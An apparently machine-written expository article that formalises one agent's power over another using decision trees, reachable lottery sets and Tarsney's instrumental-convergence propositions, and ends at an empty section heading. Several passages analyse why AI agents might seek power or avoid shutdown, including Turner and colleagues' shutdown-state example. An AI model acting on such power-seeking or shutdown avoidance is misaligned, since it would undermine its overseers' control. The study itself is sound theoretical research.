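# Measuring one agent's power over another in sequential decision problems

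## Decision trees, lotteries and what power over someone means

In decision theory and game theory, a measure of power describes how far an agent can influence what happens. When several agents choose in sequence, one agent's move can widen or narrow what another can later bring about. For example, a landlord who changes the locks narrows what a tenant can do that evening, and a parliament that passes a new statute can widen what a regulator can do for decades. Philosophers, decision theorists and researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed formal measures of these effects. Some rank situations by the range of results an agent could produce from them. Others average over the goals an agent might have, count the goals it could attain, or use information theory to measure how much its actions affect later events. A few score one agent's effect on another directly. Every measure raises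 the questions of whether it works without knowledge of what anyone ultimately wants and what it assumes about how the other agent behaves.

### Trees, strategies and lotteries

The simplest starting point is the decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in sequence, ending in final outcomes. The agent picks the next branch at each choice node, while a random event with probabilities fixed in advance determines it at each chance node. Tarsney (2025) uses this framework in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* to address a question about AI, but it fits any agent that makes several choices in a row. Tarsney's trees are finite, and he assumes at least three possible outcomes.

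For example, a traveller can book a flight to Bangkok today or wait until tomorrow. If the traveller waits, then with probability 1/2 only the flight to Cardiff has a seat left, and the traveller goes there. Otherwise the Cardiff flight is full and the traveller can choose between Bangkok and Amsterdam. This decision tree has two choice nodes, one chance node and three outcomes.

A strategy is a plan that covers every point where the agent has a choice. The traveller's strategy has two entries, one for today and one for tomorrow in case the choice between Bangkok and Amsterdam comes up. It includes the second entry even if the traveller books today, although the entry then makes no difference. A strategy and a tree together determine a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Even a guaranteed trip to Bangkok is a lottery, one that gives Bangkok probability 1.

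| Strategy | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book Bangkok today | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait, then Bangkok if there is a choice | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Wait, then Amsterdam if there is a choice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The reachable set of a tree *t*, written L(*t*), contains every lottery the agent can bring about by some strategy. It holds more than the three rows of the table, because a strategy may include tossing a coin. If the traveller lets a fair coin decide between the first two rows, the result is Cardiff with probability 1/4 and Bangkok with probability 3/4. In general, an agent who can reach two lotteries can also reach every mixture of them. In other words, L(*t*) is convex.

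With three outcomes, a triangle with corners labelled Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam can show all this. Each corner represents the certainty of that city, each edge represents the lotteries between the two cities at its ends, and the centre represents equal chances of all three. The traveller's reachable set is a smaller triangle inside the large one. Its corners are the Bangkok corner, the midpoint of the edge from Cardiff to Bangkok, and the midpoint of the edge from Cardiff to Amsterdam. Most of the large triangle is out of reach. For instance, no strategy gives Cardiff a probability above 1/2.

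A subtree is the part of a tree that remains to be played from a given point, and it has its own reachable set. Booking today leads to a trivial subtree whose reachable set is a single point, the Bangkok corner. Waiting leads to a subtree whose reachable set is the line between the two halfway points. These reachable sets don't depend on which city the traveller likes.

### Expected utility and the value of a subtree

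Decision theorists represent an agent's final goals by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. When chance is involved, these numbers must record more than the order of the agent's preferences if we are to predict its choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a small example. Suppose one pair of prizes has utilities 2 and 4, another pair has 0 and 5, and a coin toss decides which prize of a pair the agent gets. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair has the higher average. If the numbers recorded only order, we could replace the 5 with 10, but the averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second pair would have the higher one.

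Frank Ramsey (1926) and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) solved this by using lotteries to measure the distance between outcomes. If the traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, we can give these utilities 1 and 0. If the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 probability of Cardiff and a 1/4 probability of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

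The 0 and the 1 are conventions, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff would represent the same preferences. For the same reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, comparing one person's utilities with another's requires a further assumption. This complicates any measure that weighs one agent's gain against another's loss.

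An expected-utility maximiser follows a strategy whose lottery has the highest expected utility. For the traveller, booking today is worth 3/4. Waiting and then choosing Bangkok is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8, and waiting and then choosing Amsterdam is worth 1/2. So the traveller waits, and goes to Bangkok if the choice comes up.

Tarsney writes *u*(*t*) for the value of subtree *t* to an agent with utility function *u*, and defines it as the highest expected utility of any lottery in L(*t*). For this traveller, the subtree after "wait" has a value of 7/8. The worse lottery in the subtree doesn't lower this value, because the traveller will not choose it. Averaging 7/8 and 1/2 would give 11/16, which is less than the 3/4 from booking, and would wrongly lead the traveller to book today to avoid a trip to Amsterdam that nobody is going to force on them.

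This reasoning assumes the agent is certain that its utilities will stay the same and that it will keep maximising. If not, someone who expects to pick Amsterdam in a weak moment has a good reason to book now. The assumption has two consequences that matter later. The agent ranks subtrees by a fixed standard, regardless of the alternatives or how it reached the choice. Adding lotteries to a subtree can raise its value but never lower it.

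Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a few principles behaves as if it maximises expected utility. One of the principles is transitivity: an agent who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and Cardiff to Bangkok must also prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. The usual defence of transitivity is that a person with circular preferences would pay to trade round the circle and end up with the original ticket and less money. Some writers also argue that any process that optimises agents will eliminate those open to such losses, so capable agents will end up maximising expected utility. Tarsney is sceptical of that argument and calls the assumption that agents maximise expected utility a substantive one. He defends it more narrowly, on the grounds that it constrains how an agent pursues its ends and is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

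### Nodes that belong to another agent

Now suppose that a clerk at the airline, rather than chance, decides which seats are on sale tomorrow. The chance node now belongs to another agent, so the diagram has become a game tree. The traveller's strategy no longer determines a lottery, because the probability of 1/2 is gone. "Wait, then Bangkok" could end in Cardiff for certain, in Bangkok for certain, or in any mixture of the two, depending on the clerk's strategy. What the traveller can reach therefore depends on what we assume about the clerk. We can put a probability on what the clerk will do, which turns the node back into a chance node. We can assume that the clerk is out to spoil the trip and see what the traveller can still secure. Or we can give the clerk a utility function and work out the clerk's best move.

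Much of the literature uses a different model, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The agent collects a numerical reward at each step and tries to maximise the discounted sum *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 10. Writers in this tradition say "policy" where decision theorists say "strategy". Tarsney stresses that the standard process runs forever through a finite set of states, whereas the decision trees he uses end and allow any utility function over final outcomes, including those that can't be broken up into a sum of rewards. The Markov model is better suited to situations that an agent can leave and return to. A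 Markov game has several agents, each with its own rewards, and the next state depends on what all of them do. If every agent but one follows a fixed policy that depends only on the present state, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

### Power to and power over

Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, describes two rival traditions in political theory. In one, power is a relation between an agent and outcomes. Thomas Hobbes in 1651 called it the means to obtain some future good, and Peter Morriss more recently called it a capacity to effect outcomes. In the other, power is a relation between agents. Robert Dahl's classic formula from 1957 is that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do ...".

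Theorists disagree about whether either notion reduces to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), some treat power over others as one capacity among many, the capacity to impose one's will on people, while others think the two concepts are fundamentally different. Pansardi's *'Power to' and 'Power over'* (2011) argues that they are two aspects of a single concept. Abizadeh sides with those who put outcomes first. He thinks people came to equate all social power with power over others because they followed Max Weber in assuming that power requires overcoming resistance. But an agent can also get things done because other people help.

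Defining the formal measures does not require settling this question, but it does require distinguishing "power to" from "power over". "Power to" is an agent's ability to make outcomes more or less probable, which is also how Tarsney understands "power". "Power over" is an agent's ability to change what another agent can bring about, does or receives. This definition is broad because theorists have focused on different effects. Dahl's formula concerns what B does. Steven Lukes in 1974 tied power over B to effects that run against B's interests, and so to what B receives. Several of the formal measures concern what B can bring about, whether or not B ever tries.

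Both notions refer to an ability, and an agent can have an ability without using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lukes had come to hold a similar view by 2005, that power is a potentiality which may never become actual.

### The gate example

A very small game can distinguish these notions. It has two agents, A and B, and three outcomes, *x*, *y* and *z*. A moves first and has three options.

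- Open: B may choose any of the three outcomes.
- Narrow: B may choose *x* or *y*.
- Shut: B chooses nothing, and a random draw gives each outcome probability 1/3.

A has no further move. The lotteries again form a triangle, now with *x*, *y* and *z* at its corners. After Open, B's reachable set is the full triangle, since B can choose any corner for certain and reach every other point by randomising. After Narrow, it is the edge from *x* to *y*, where *z* has probability 0. After Shut, it is the single point at the centre of the triangle.

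Suppose that B likes *x* best. B then picks *x* whether A plays Open or Narrow, so A's choice makes no difference to what B does or receives. Under Narrow, B loses only the ability to bring about *z*. If B instead ranks *z* first and *x* second, Narrow makes B pick *x*, which B would not otherwise have done, and A has power over B in exactly Dahl's sense. An observer who knows nothing of B's preferences cannot tell these two cases apart, but can still see that B's reachable set has shrunk from a triangle to an edge. Reachable sets are attractive because they can be compared without knowing B's preferences, but this is also a reason for some unease, since a set can shrink through the loss of an option that B might never have wanted.

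A can take away every choice B has without having the power to choose the outcome. Playing Narrow rules out *z*, and playing Shut fixes the chance of each outcome at 1/3, but no move makes *x* certain whatever B prefers. To be sure of getting *x*, A would have to know enough about B's preferences to predict B's pick.

A moves only once and B then acts alone, so each of A's options leads to an ordinary decision tree with B as its only agent. B's reachable set in that subtree does not depend on any guess about A, though it would if A had another move later. A's power over B therefore consists entirely of choosing which subtree B gets. Measuring that power, or even determining whether Narrow leaves B better placed than Shut, requires a way to compare subtrees.

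## Ranking subtrees by the lotteries they make reachable

One way to compare two subtrees is to check whether the agent can bring about in one everything it could bring about in the other. If it can, it gives up nothing by entering the first, whatever it wants. Tarsney builds four rankings on this idea. Two compare the sets of reachable lotteries directly, and two compare them after relabelling the outcomes. All four leave many pairs unranked, and he proves that no ranking that covers every pair could pass his test.

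### The random agent as a test

We judge a ranking of subtrees by whether it helps us predict what an agent will choose when we know nothing about its final goals. Tarsney imagines an agent that has a randomly drawn utility function and must choose between two subtrees. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the draw must meet three conditions.

- It is symmetric. Exchanging utilities between outcomes never changes how likely an assignment is. Utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0 for *x*, *y* and *z* are exactly as likely as 0.4, 0 and 1.
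- It is regular. With three outcomes, the possible assignments fill a cube, and every part of the cube with positive volume has positive probability.
- It is almost surely non-uniform. The probability that all outcomes get the same utility is zero, because an agent like that would have no goals to speak of.

A random agent maximises the expected value of a utility function drawn in this way, and picks at random between equally good options. The conditions still allow very different populations of agents, including one where most agents are happy with nearly anything and one where most care about a single outcome. A ranking passes the test only if it holds under every permitted distribution.

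Suppose a ranking puts subtree *s* above subtree *t*, and a random agent chooses between them. The ranking is weakly instrumentally convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose *s* as *t*, strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose *s*, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses *s* with probability 1. The name comes from the literature on AI risk, where a convergent instrumental goal is one that helps achieve a wide range of final goals.

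The test concerns an agent choosing for itself, but in the gate example A chooses for B. We can apply the test there by asking what B would pick if B had A's move. If B would pick Open over Shut whatever its goals, then A puts B in a worse position by playing Shut.

### Inclusion and interiority

Subtree *s* ranks at least as high as *t* by inclusion if every lottery in L(*t*) is also in L(*s*), and strictly higher if L(*s*) also contains a lottery that L(*t*) lacks. The region for *t* in the triangle of lotteries then lies inside the region for *s*, though the two may share part of a border.

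Interiority is a stricter condition that requires L(*t*) to lie in the interior of L(*s*). This means that each lottery in L(*t*) has some positive distance ε such that every lottery within ε of it also belongs to L(*s*). (We measure distance in the plane of the triangle, since probabilities must add up to 1.) The region for *t* sits inside the region for *s* without touching its border, so moving from *t* to *s* adds possibilities in every direction.

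Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that strict inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The geometry of expected utility in the triangle helps explain why. For a given utility function, lotteries with the same expected utility lie on a straight line, and the lines for different levels are parallel. The agent's best lottery in a region is where the line last touches the region as it slides towards higher utility.

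Suppose L(*t*) is a proper subset of L(*s*). The agent's best lottery in *t* is also available in *s*, so the agent never strictly prefers *t*. If it is indifferent, it picks *t* half the time. We still need to show that some agents strictly prefer *s*.

Take a lottery *l* that is in L(*s*) but not in L(*t*). L(*t*) is convex, and it contains its own border because a finite tree has only finitely many strategies without randomisation. By the separating hyperplane theorem, we can therefore draw a straight line with *l* on one side and all of L(*t*) on the other. (With more than three outcomes, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.) Some utility function *u* has constant expected utility along this line and gives *l* a higher expected utility than everything in L(*t*), by at least some margin δ > 0. If we change the utility of each outcome by less than δ/2, the expected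 utility of any lottery also changes by less than δ/2, so *l* still has the higher expected utility. These nearby utility functions fill a region of positive volume, and regularity gives that region positive probability. A random agent therefore strictly prefers *s* with some probability *q* > 0, and chooses *s* with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, which is more than 1/2.

Open and Narrow in the gate example illustrate this. Let *l* be the lottery that gives *z* for certain, which B can reach only after Open, and let *u* give *z* utility 1 and the other two outcomes 0. The margin δ is 1, so any agent whose utility is above 1/2 for *z* and below 1/2 for both *x* and *y* strictly prefers Open. Inclusion isn't absolutely convergent, because an agent who likes *x* best can get *x* after either Open or Narrow, and might pick Narrow.

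Proposition 2 is that interiority is absolutely convergent. Let *l* now be the agent's best lottery in L(*t*). Since *l* is in the interior of L(*s*), every lottery close enough to *l* is also in L(*s*). Almost surely, the agent prefers some outcome to another. Moving a little probability from the worse outcome to the better one gives a lottery that is still in L(*s*) and has a higher expected utility than anything in L(*t*). The agent therefore strictly prefers *s*. For instance, after Open, B could replace Shut's even lottery with one that gives 0.34 to its favourite outcome, 0.323 to its least favourite, and the rest to the third, and B can do much better still.

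Because the preference is strict, B will also accept some risk to satisfy it. Suppose B can escape Shut by taking a gamble that leads to B's worst outcome with probability *p* and to Open otherwise. Let B's best outcome have utility 1, its worst 0 and the remaining one *m*. The gamble has expected utility 1 − *p*, while Shut has expected utility (1 + *m*)/3, which is at most 2/3. So B takes the gamble whenever *p* is below 1/3, whatever its preferences. But only a B that ranks *z* first would take any risk to move from Narrow to Open.

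### Relabelling the outcomes

Suppose one subtree lets the agent choose between *x* and *y*, and another always leads to *z*. Inclusion does not rank them, because the choice between *x* and *y* never yields *z*. But the agent has more control in the first subtree. Tarsney argues that if we want to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals, its power shouldn't depend on which particular outcomes it can bring about.

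He therefore allows us to permute the outcomes before comparing. Permuted inclusion ranks *s* at least as high as *t* if some permutation π turns every lottery in L(*t*) into a lottery in L(*s*). It ranks *s* strictly higher if L(*s*) also contains lotteries outside this relabelled copy of L(*t*). Permuted interiority requires the copy to lie in the interior of L(*s*). With three outcomes, the permutations are the rotations and reflections of the triangle, so we can rotate or reflect the region for *t* to fit it inside the region for *s*. In the example above, exchanging *z* and *x* moves the certainty of *z* to the *x* corner, which is on the edge between *x* and *y*, so the choice between *x* and *y* ranks higher.

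According to Tarsney's Proposition 3, permuted inclusion is weakly convergent, but its strict form is not strictly convergent. The argument for weak convergence first compares L(*t*) with its copy in L(*s*). Suppose the permutation exchanges *x* and *y*. For every utility function that favours L(*t*) over the copy, exchanging the utilities of *x* and *y* gives a function that favours the copy, and symmetry makes the two functions equally likely. A random agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either set. Adding the other lotteries in L(*s*) cannot make *s* less attractive.

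Tarsney states this for any permutation, but it holds only for permutations that swap outcomes in pairs and leave the rest alone. Rotations can break it. For example, rotating a lottery that gives *x*, *y* and *z* probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) can produce (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). An agent prefers the unrotated lottery exactly when its utility for *x* is above the average of its utilities for *y* and *z*. If nearly all agents want one outcome and care little for the other two, and each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, then an agent prefers the rotated lottery about two times in three. But permuted inclusion, as Tarsney defines it, ranks the two lotteries equally. Permuted interiority has the same problem, since we could surround the unrotated lottery with a very small triangle of further options without changing which side these agents prefer. Both results hold if we allow only pairwise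 swaps, but then we can no longer chain judgements of equal power, because two swaps in a row can produce a rotation.

Permuted inclusion fails the strict grade even when the permutation only exchanges two outcomes. In Tarsney's example, an agent can go up or down. Going up gives the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), or any mixture of the two. If we exchange *x* and *y*, the lottery from going up becomes (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which is one of the options from going down, so down ranks strictly higher.

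Outcome *z* has probability 1/6 in every lottery, so only *x* and *y* matter. An agent who prefers *x* to *y* goes up, since going up gives *x* a probability of 1/2 and going down gives it at most 1/3. An agent who prefers *y* goes down. The two preferences are equally likely, so a random agent goes down exactly half the time. The extra lottery, (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), is useful only to agents who would go down even without it.

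Permuted interiority avoids this problem and is strictly convergent (Proposition 4). Tarsney proves this in an appendix. With the restriction to pairwise exchanges, the proof goes roughly as follows. If L(*t*) lies inside L(*s*), the result follows from Proposition 1. Otherwise L(*t*) and its copy are different regions of the same size and shape, so neither contains the other. Some utility functions therefore rank L(*t*) above the copy, and others do the reverse. If we move gradually from a function of one kind to a function of the other, we pass through one that ranks the two equally. That function ranks *s* strictly above both, because the copy lies in the interior of L(*s*), so L(*s*) contains a lottery better than the best one in the copy. By continuity, some nearby functions rank L(*t*) slightly above the copy and still rank *s* above L(*t*).

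Agents who prefer the copy to L(*t*) also choose *s* over *t*, since *s* contains the copy. Exactly as many agents prefer L(*t*) to the copy, but some of them choose *s* too, so more agents choose *s* than *t*.

The relation is not absolutely convergent, though. Let *t* be the single lottery (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and let *s* offer a choice among (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0.75, 0.2, 0.05) and (0.75, 0.05, 0.2). Exchanging *x* and *y* turns the lottery in *t* into (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which is the centre of the triangle that *s* makes reachable, so *s* ranks higher. But an agent who cares only about *y* gets it with probability 0.8 in *t* and at most 0.2 in *s*.

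### The four relations in the gate example

Open's full triangle contains Narrow's edge and Shut's central point, so Open ranks above both by inclusion. Open also ranks above Shut by interiority, but not above Narrow, because Narrow's edge lies on the triangle's border.

None of the four relations ranks Narrow against Shut, because the centre of the triangle is not on the edge from *x* to *y*. Relabelling doesn't change this, since every permutation maps each edge to an edge and fixes the centre.

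| Relation | Highest grade it passes | Pairs it ranks in the gate example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | Strict | Open above Narrow, Open above Shut |
| Interiority | Absolute | Open above Shut |
| Permuted inclusion | Weak, with pairwise exchanges | Open above Narrow, Open above Shut |
| Permuted interiority | Strict, with pairwise exchanges | Open above Shut |

We can still predict how a random agent would choose between Narrow and Shut. Narrow is worth the higher of the agent's utilities for *x* and *y*, and Shut is worth the average of all three utilities. If *x* or *y* is the agent's favourite, or ties for favourite, Narrow gives the agent its highest utility, which is more than the average. So Shut can be better only if *z* is the sole favourite. By symmetry, each outcome is equally likely to be the sole favourite, so this has probability at most 1/3. The agent therefore picks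 Narrow with probability at least 2/3.

The true figure is always higher, because some agents who like *z* best also pick Narrow. If such an agent has utilities of 1 for *z*, *m* for its second choice and 0 for its last, Narrow is worth *m* and Shut is worth (1 + *m*)/3, so it picks Narrow whenever *m* is above 1/2. If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, half of the agents who like *z* best pick Narrow, and the overall probability of picking Narrow is 5/6.

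Inclusion does rank Open and Narrow. An agent strictly prefers Open only if *z* is its sole favourite, and otherwise picks between the two at random, so it picks Open with probability at most 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. The choice that none of the relations covers is therefore more predictable than this one, which inclusion covers. The ranking by inclusion still passes the strict grade if we add "Narrow above Shut" to it. Tarsney also says that relations somewhat weaker than permuted interiority can pass it.

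The four relations don't rank this pair because each requires the whole of one region to fit inside another, with at most one relabelling. The argument for Narrow relies instead on two of the three possible favourites remaining available, and it doesn't hold for every B. If B wants *z* and is indifferent between *x* and *y*, Narrow gives it nothing of value, while Shut still gives it a one-in-three chance of *z*.

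### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney uses inclusion and interiority to explain why several things seem useful for almost any goal. Survival is the simplest case. A dead agent has no choices left, so its reachable set is a single lottery over what happens without it. If a living agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, survival ranks at least as high as death by inclusion. It typically ranks higher by interiority too, unless the lottery after death lies on the border of what the living agent can reach. This comparison is somewhat idealised, since a living agent that does nothing may still affect others in ways a dead one would not.

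Agents that like having options do not always protect their lives. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent that picks at random among complete plans will probably play, because most plans begin with a round of roulette. Inclusion does not rank the two options. Playing always carries at least a 1/6 chance of death, so it cannot reproduce the certain survival of the safe option, however many later choices it brings.

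Free information is more plausibly useful. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely illnesses, and a doctor has two drugs, each of which cures only one of the illnesses. Without a test, either drug cures the patient with probability 1/2. A free and perfect test puts a chance node before the same choice of drugs. The doctor can now make the probability of a cure 1 by following the result, 0 by going against it, or 1/2 by ignoring it.

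Free information never removes a lottery from the reachable set, because the agent can ignore it. If the agent takes the same action whatever it learns, the lotteries on the different branches average out to the lottery that the action offered at the start. Tarsney connects this with I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser.

Both results hold only if the probabilities at chance nodes are independent of the agent's plans. Gallow gives a case in which they are not. An agent that wants only paperclips will soon decide whether to hand one over. Yesterday an infallible predictor gave the agent 100 paperclips if and only if it foresaw that the agent would hand one over. The agent can hear the prediction for free or pay 90 paperclips not to hear it. If it hears the prediction, it will have no reason to hand over the paperclip, so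 the predictor will have given it nothing. Suppose the agent always picks the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If it stays ignorant, it will then hand over the paperclip and end up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. An agent that foresees this pays for ignorance. An agent that could commit to a plan in advance would keep its 90 paperclips, and Gallow uses the case to separate these two views of rational choice. The node that determines the award belongs to the predictor, a second agent who responds to what the first is going to do, so it is not really a chance node, although it looks like one.

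Interiority might apply to all-purpose resources such as money and energy. If more money makes an agent more effective at whatever it tries to do, its reachable set grows in every direction, and every agent with any goals will want the money. Tarsney considers this link more tenuous than the other two, because few resources help with every end. He also accepts that real choices seldom satisfy inclusion or interiority, since most options close off something that others leave open. For example, someone who takes a well-paid job gains money but loses free time.

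### The same order in Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process there may be no final outcomes, so we need a substitute for lotteries. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy records how much of its discounted time the process spends in each state, and what the agent does there. For a process that starts in state *x*, the weight on state *x*′ and action *a*′ is

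*f*(*x*′, *a*′) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(state *x*′ and action *a*′ at step *t*).

The weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that spends one step in its starting state and then stays in another state forever has a weight of 0.1 on the starting state and 0.9 on the other. For a utility function *u* over states and actions, the value of a policy is the average of *u* under these weights, divided by 1 − γ. Occupancy measures therefore behave like lotteries. Like reachable sets, the set F(*x*) of all occupancy measures the agent can produce from *x* is convex.

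Oberman ranks *x* at least as high as *x*′ when F(*x*) contains F(*x*′). This holds exactly when the optimal value at *x* is at least as high as at *x*′ for every utility function. Containment implies the inequality because a larger set can't have a lower maximum. For the converse, suppose F(*x*′) contains a measure that F(*x*) lacks. A separating hyperplane then gives a utility function for which *x*′ has the higher optimal value, as in the proof of Proposition 1. So the order doesn't depend on anyone's goals or on a distribution over goals.

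Oberman compares it to an older result in statistics. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell discusses a definition under which one experiment is more informative than another if every risk (expected loss) attainable with the second is attainable with the first. He shows that this holds whenever we can reproduce the second experiment from the results of the first, for example by adding noise, but the converse was still open in general. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gives a new proof that the two conditions are equivalent and removes an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. In both settings, we compare what is attainable, so we don't have to guess which decision problem someone will face.

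Taken literally, however, Oberman's order never ranks two different states of the same process. Under a utility function that gives 1 for every step spent in *x*′ and 0 otherwise, an agent that starts in *x*′ collects 1 immediately. An agent that starts in *x* has to reach *x*′ first, so its return is discounted by at least one step and is lower. The same argument works with *x* and *x*′ exchanged. But the order can rank the same state under different rules. If A takes away one of B's actions and changes nothing else, B's set of occupancy measures can only shrink, so B's optimal value cannot rise for any utility function. Oberman's own application similarly compares a person in one situation at different degrees of reliance on an adviser.

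To compare different states, we have to relabel them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) do this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with a similar record of discounted visits to states. In the example, an agent in a state on the left can stay there, or go back and forth between it and a neighbouring state where it cannot stay. An agent in a state on the right has the same two options and can also move to the neighbouring state and remain there. If we swap the labels of the left pair and the right pair, the visit records available on the left become two of the three available on the right, so the right state "contains a copy" of what the left one offers. As Thorstad (2026) presents the definition in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the relabelling may only swap states in pairs, which is the restriction that permuted inclusion needs.

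Thorstad objects to treating relabelled copies as equivalent. In Turner and colleagues' example, the agent can also enter a shutdown state that it can never leave, and this state offers less than either side. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave, and where nothing happens except some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything on the left and on the right, and the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. One could accept this, but then designers could keep agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland. One could instead say that a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same, but then we can't infer much from the number of states an agent could reach, as the original argument that agents will avoid shutdown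 did.

The objection also applies to permuted inclusion and permuted interiority, which treat outcomes as interchangeable too. They rank a choice among a hundred nearly identical outcomes above a choice between two very different ones. Ordinary inclusion and interiority avoid the objection because they don't rely on symmetry. If L(*s*) contains L(*t*), then *s* is at least as good as *t* for each agent individually, including an agent who can't tell the similar outcomes apart.

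### Whether the usefulness of power is trivial

Gallow raises a different worry, which applies most directly to the simplest definitions. If we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then power is useful for any end by definition. Cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes from this that future machines will collect them.

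Tarsney replies that the power Gallow describes is relative to the agent's actual ends, whereas inclusion and interiority are defined without reference to them. He concedes that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary, but denies that this makes them uninteresting. The propositions imply that agents will make sacrifices and take risks to gain power, and they apply to survival, information and, more loosely, resources. He also compares them to Good's theorem, which people find informative even though information is almost never free.

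This seems right but incomplete. The propositions do apply to some choices with drawbacks, as the gamble to escape Shut shows. But how large a drawback an agent will accept depends on its utilities, and Gallow points out that the value of having something doesn't settle whether it is rational to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure.

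Gallow also doubts that more options are always better. A longer menu takes longer to read, and having more options than other people can cause resentment. Tarsney's framework can account for these drawbacks if we describe them as part of the outcomes. A meal chosen from a long menu is then a different outcome from the same meal chosen from a short one. The longer menu therefore no longer includes the shorter one's outcomes, so the theorem still holds but doesn't apply to this case.

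Taken to its limit, this leaves the relations very little to rank. Gallow calls a decision a "grand world" decision if its outcomes record which option the agent chose, and he argues that real decisions are like this because agents may care which option they chose. No outcome of such a decision can follow from two different options, so neither reachable set can include the other. Interiority also fails, even after relabelling, because a set of lotteries that all give some outcome probability zero has no interior. Only permuted inclusion can still apply, and it passes only the weak grade.

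In practice, measuring power over others requires deciding how much of A's behaviour to include in the description of what B gets. In the gate example, Open includes Narrow because *x* counts as the same outcome whether or not A has ruled out *z*. If B resents the restriction, then *x* after Narrow is a different and worse outcome than *x* after Open, and B's two reachable sets do not overlap. We would then need to know something about B's preferences to say that Narrow leaves B with less power.

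## Why no complete ranking can ignore goals altogether

None of the four relations built on inclusion orders Narrow and Shut, even though a random agent picks Narrow at least two times in three. A less strict ranking might order more pairs, but Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover every pair of subtrees and still predict which one an agent is likelier to choose (Proposition 5). A complete ranking must place at least one member of every pair at least as high as the other, and he describes a pair where doing so in either direction fails his test.

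### Strike and Raise

The example works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With only *x*, *y* and *z*, the two subtrees are as follows.

- Strike: the agent rules out one outcome, and a fair coin decides between the other two.
- Raise: the agent picks one outcome, which then has probability 3/5, while the other two have probability 1/5 each.

An agent that is content with every outcome but one can rule out the bad outcome under Strike and get utility 1 for certain. Under Raise, the bad outcome keeps a probability of at least 1/5, so the agent can get at most 4/5. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the other two gets what it wants with probability 1/2 under Strike and 3/5 under Raise.

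| Utilities of best, middle and worst outcome | Value of Strike | Value of Raise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| 1, *m*, 0 | (1 + *m*)/2 | (3 + *m*)/5 |

The last row covers every agent with any preferences, since we can always set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. Comparing the two values shows that an agent prefers Strike exactly when *m* is above 1/3.

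Suppose everyone in a population has utilities 1, 1 and 0, and each outcome is equally likely to be the bad one. Everyone then picks Strike. This distribution is symmetric and nobody in it is indifferent among all three outcomes, but it isn't regular, because it puts all its probability on three points of the cube of possible utilities. We can make it regular by drawing an agent's utilities this way with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 drawing all three independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Every part of the cube then has positive probability, so the distribution meets all three of Tarsney's conditions, and at least 99% of agents still pick Strike. If we do the same with agents who want only one outcome, at least 99% pick Raise. We can bring either figure as close to 100% as we like by replacing 0.99 with a number closer to 1.

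A complete ranking has to put Strike at least as high as Raise, or Raise at least as high as Strike. In the first case, even the weak grade of Tarsney's test requires a random agent to be at least as likely to pick Strike as Raise under every permitted distribution, but agents who want only one outcome almost never pick Strike. In the second case, the population that is content with two outcomes provides the counterexample. A tie fails too, because it puts each subtree at least as high as the other. The proof uses only this pair, so it applies even to rankings that aren't transitive.

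The test counts choices and ignores how much they matter. In Tarsney's general version with 100 outcomes, Strike gives each of the 99 remaining outcomes a probability of 1/99, while Raise gives the chosen outcome 3/102 and every other outcome 1/102. An agent that wants only one outcome is nearly three times as likely to get it with Raise as with Strike, while an agent that wants to avoid only one outcome does better with Strike, but by less than one percentage point.

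### Getting the best and avoiding the worst

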